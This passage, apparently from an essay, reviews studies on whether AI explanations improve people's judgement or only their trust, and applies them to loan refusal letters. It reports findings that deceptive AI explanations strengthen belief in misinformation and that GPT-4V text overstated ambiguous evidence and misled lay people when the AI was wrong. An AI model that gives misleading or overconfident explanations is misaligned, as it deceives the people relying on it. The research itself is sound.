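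A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction*, has since distinguished more clearly between satisfaction and learning. In it, 189 Americans practised choosing the best age for imaginary people to claim a state pension, then took a test without help. The useful explanations gave a reason, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The empty ones only restated that the recommended age would bring the most money.

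In the test, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. But people given empty explanations were not detectably more satisfied with their practice than people given none, so this experiment does not support the idea that any explanation satisfies people more than none.

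*Beyond Satisfaction* summarises other research with similarly mixed results. In one study, empty explanations increased agreement with an AI classifier, but in another they increased trust only when they appeared to come from a human. A lender therefore cannot count on empty explanations to reassure applicants.

### Misleading reasons and unnoticed mistakes

An explanation can also be detailed and still leave out what matters. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed 41 domain experts either a model or one of several explanations of it. Experts who saw how the model worked generally found it untrustworthy. Misleading explanations led others to trust it, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations were not causal. Their trust depended most on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. As with the manipulated attributions described earlier,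 readers could not see what the explanation concealed.

Language models make it easy to produce fluent explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations could strengthen belief in misinformation.

An honest and complete explanation can still fail to improve people's judgment. Yao summarises a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which greater transparency helped people predict what a model would do but did not reliably help them notice its mistakes or make better decisions. Someone who knows exactly how the invented lender treats a high card balance can predict its decision, but needs other knowledge to see that the decision is wrong. Yao also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, right or wrong.

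Yao's experiment suggests that explaining an AI's advice may do little to stop people from agreeing with it when it is wrong. Participants judged whether short news items were true, saw the AI's advice, and judged again. When the advice was wrong, about 61% ended up agreeing with it. The figure was about the same whether they saw only the AI's prediction or also a SHAP display of the words that had influenced it.

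Yao also revealed the SHAP values one at a time, and one version added a cue meant to make people more cautious. Fewer people who saw the cue ended up agreeing with wrong advice, but they may also have accepted less of the correct advice. The statistical evidence for these differences was limited.

### Explanations written by language models

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of skin disease, provides the clearest recent evidence on persuasive text. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

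In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph with and without help from an AI model, which classified ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help raised or lowered people's accuracy.

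| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text explanations helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the text would do worse than the prediction alone once accuracy fell below about 58%. A more accurate model would make the text safer to follow, but wouldn't make people better at spotting the remaining errors.

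Lay people believed the explanations even when dermatologists judged them low quality. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the study, Zewe says lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The language model rarely invented symptoms. It more often described an ambiguous feature, such as a slightly irregular border, as clear support for the AI's answer. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people with less experience may treat the explanation as evidence in its own right, while experts can check it against what they know.

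When the AI was wrong, the evidence for a difference between text and the bare prediction was only moderate (p = 0.035). Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. More cautious text might have done less harm.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. AI help raised the share of correct first answers by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The improvement was smallest with text explanations, at 17.7 points, though the differences between explanation types were not statistically clear. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that physicians check an explanation against what they already know.

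That is plausible, but the difficulty of the task may explain part of the result. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The lay participants started at 69.7% and could lose much more. The researchers also gave the harder task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But a student who could not recognise the disease would also meet that definition, even without following the AI.

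Other research suggests that medical training offers only partial protection. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and others, who found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained many errors.

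More people deferred to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Among physicians given text explanations, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group, so the main argument for asking people to judge first comes from cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Arguments for and against an answer

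A language model can also argue against the answer it is explaining. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished secondary school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

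The researchers report how many right answers participants accepted and how many of the participants' judgements were correct. The share of wrong answers participants accepted can be calculated from those figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
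| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only these explanations clearly lowered the share of wrong answers people accepted. But people who saw the AI's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, because they accepted more of the right answers. With about 200 judgements in each group, differences of less than roughly 10 points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is a good reason to test two-sided explanations but does not prove that they work.

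The study also shows that whether explanations appear to increase false trust depends on how it is measured. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that one-sided explanations increased it, but in their results it was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 44% among people who saw only an argument for the answer and 41% among those who saw arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more.

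A lender could include arguments on both sides in a refusal letter without using a language model. After giving its reasons, the invented lender could write: "There are also points in your favour. Most borrowers with a record like yours pay on time, and our estimate rests on only 400 of them, so the true risk could be below our limit." An applicant who reads this has a specific reason to ask for a review. The lender would have to check that the paragraph increases challenges to wrongful refusals more than challenges to sound ones.

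### When explanations improve judgement or rightly lower trust

Explanations have improved decisions in other studies too. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning made dermatologists more accurate. Their earlier work, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Together, the two results are more reassuring than a rise in trust alone. Dermatologists are trained to check the reasons against the image, while most loan applicants lack the training to check the reasons given for a credit model's score.

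The content of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Yao describes research in which explanations based on similar examples caused less overreliance than those based on features. In both cases, people had something they could check or compare. A copy of the entry in the credit file, with the date and the name of the company that reported it, would also give a loan applicant something to check.

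Yao cites an experiment by Buçinca and others in which interfaces that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but got worse ratings.

Sometimes an explanation should lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". The experts in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study who saw that a model used race and gender were right to be suspicious of it.

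Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", in which a company selects information to create a good impression, and "trust empowerment", in which it gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. The two may produce the same questionnaire results when a system is good, but their results differ when it is bad.

### Perceived fairness and the duty to give reasons

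An explanation can make a decision feel fairer without making it any fairer. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Lee and others on decisions to remove online comments. Empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but did not do the same for AI moderators. This is a single result about comments, so it is weak evidence about loans. But it suggests people may read the same explanation differently depending on who they think made the decision, which matters when a lender sends an automated refusal in an employee's name.

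To find out whether an explanation affects perceived fairness for good reasons, researchers would have to vary the basis for the decision as well as the letter explaining it. Suppose one lender refuses people because of their payment records, and another refuses them because of their ethnicity but sends the same letter. If both groups rate their treatment as equally fair, the ratings reflect the letter's wording rather than how they were treated. A good explanation would reveal why the second lender refused its applicants, so they should feel less fairly treated.

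Some people think institutions owe applicants reasons regardless of how those reasons affect trust. Atf and Lewis use the term "explicability" for an approach in which the people affected by a system can properly understand its results and, if necessary, challenge them. Similarly, under the European rules described earlier, an applicant's right to an explanation does not depend on evidence that explanations make customers more trusting, and a bank could not refuse to give an explanation because its applicants already trusted it.

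One objection is that current methods may be unable to give people the reasons they are owed. Atf and Lewis cite Ghassemi and others, who called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. If an explanation only approximates what a model did, it may look like the reason for a decision without being the real one. An institution might then show people more respect by giving them evidence that the model has been accurate for people like them.

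This objection is weaker for loans than for medical images. A lender can choose a simple model and publish its rule, or rerun a complex one to confirm that a lower card balance would have changed the result. Evidence of accuracy also can't replace individual reasons, because a model that is right for 95 in 100 applicants can still score someone using another person's missed payment. The duty to give reasons sets a higher standard than a duty to reassure, because an empty or misleading letter would fail it even if every recipient felt satisfied. An honest letter could meet it in full even if it made people suspicious.

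### From people who use advice to people who are scored

Nearly all participants in these experiments judged quiz questions, imaginary customers or photographs of strangers. A refused applicant differs from these participants in several ways, and the differences would not all change an explanation's effect in the same direction.

Applicants know more about themselves than the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study knew about a stranger's mole. If the letter lists a missed payment that never happened, a fluent explanation of why missed payments matter is unlikely to convince them that it did. But they don't know how 100 similar borrowers behaved or whether 15% is a sensible limit, so on those points they, like the study's participants, have little except the explanation to judge by. Persuasive text is therefore probably more likely to hide errors in the model than errors in the file.

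Applicants also want a particular answer. Participants paid for correct judgements have no reason to prefer acceptance or rejection, while someone who needs a loan has a motive to doubt a refusal and welcome an approval. In the copying machine experiment, an empty reason stopped working when the favour was big. If that result is sound, empty reasons may work poorly on someone who has just been refused a mortgage. Applicants could then more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting a sound decision because they dislike it. Yao cites evidence that people sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it still outperforms a human, so one wrong entry might lead an applicant to dismiss the whole score.

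The FCA's British credit card experiment comes closest to an applicant's position because participants imagined that they were the applicants, though they had only a small payment at stake. More detail made them more confident about disagreeing with a decision but did not make them better judges overall.

A lender can measure appropriate reliance among its real applicants by re-examining a random sample of refused files, whether or not the applicants complained. Suppose it checks 400 files and finds 20 wrongful refusals. Eight of those 20 applicants had complained, as had 38 of the other 380. After the lender introduces a more polished letter, it checks another 400 refused files and again finds 20 wrongful refusals. Four of these 20 applicants had complained, as had 19 of the other 380.

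Unchallenged wrongful refusals rose from 12 of 20 to 16 of 20, even though total complaints halved from 46 to 23, which a manager might take as a sign of greater trust. With samples this small, the rise could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the complaint rate among wrongly refused applicants, the lender would need about 80 wrongful refusals for each letter. If 5% of refusals are wrong, that means checking about 1,600 files per letter. The checks would also let the lender correct wrongful refusals that applicants had accepted.
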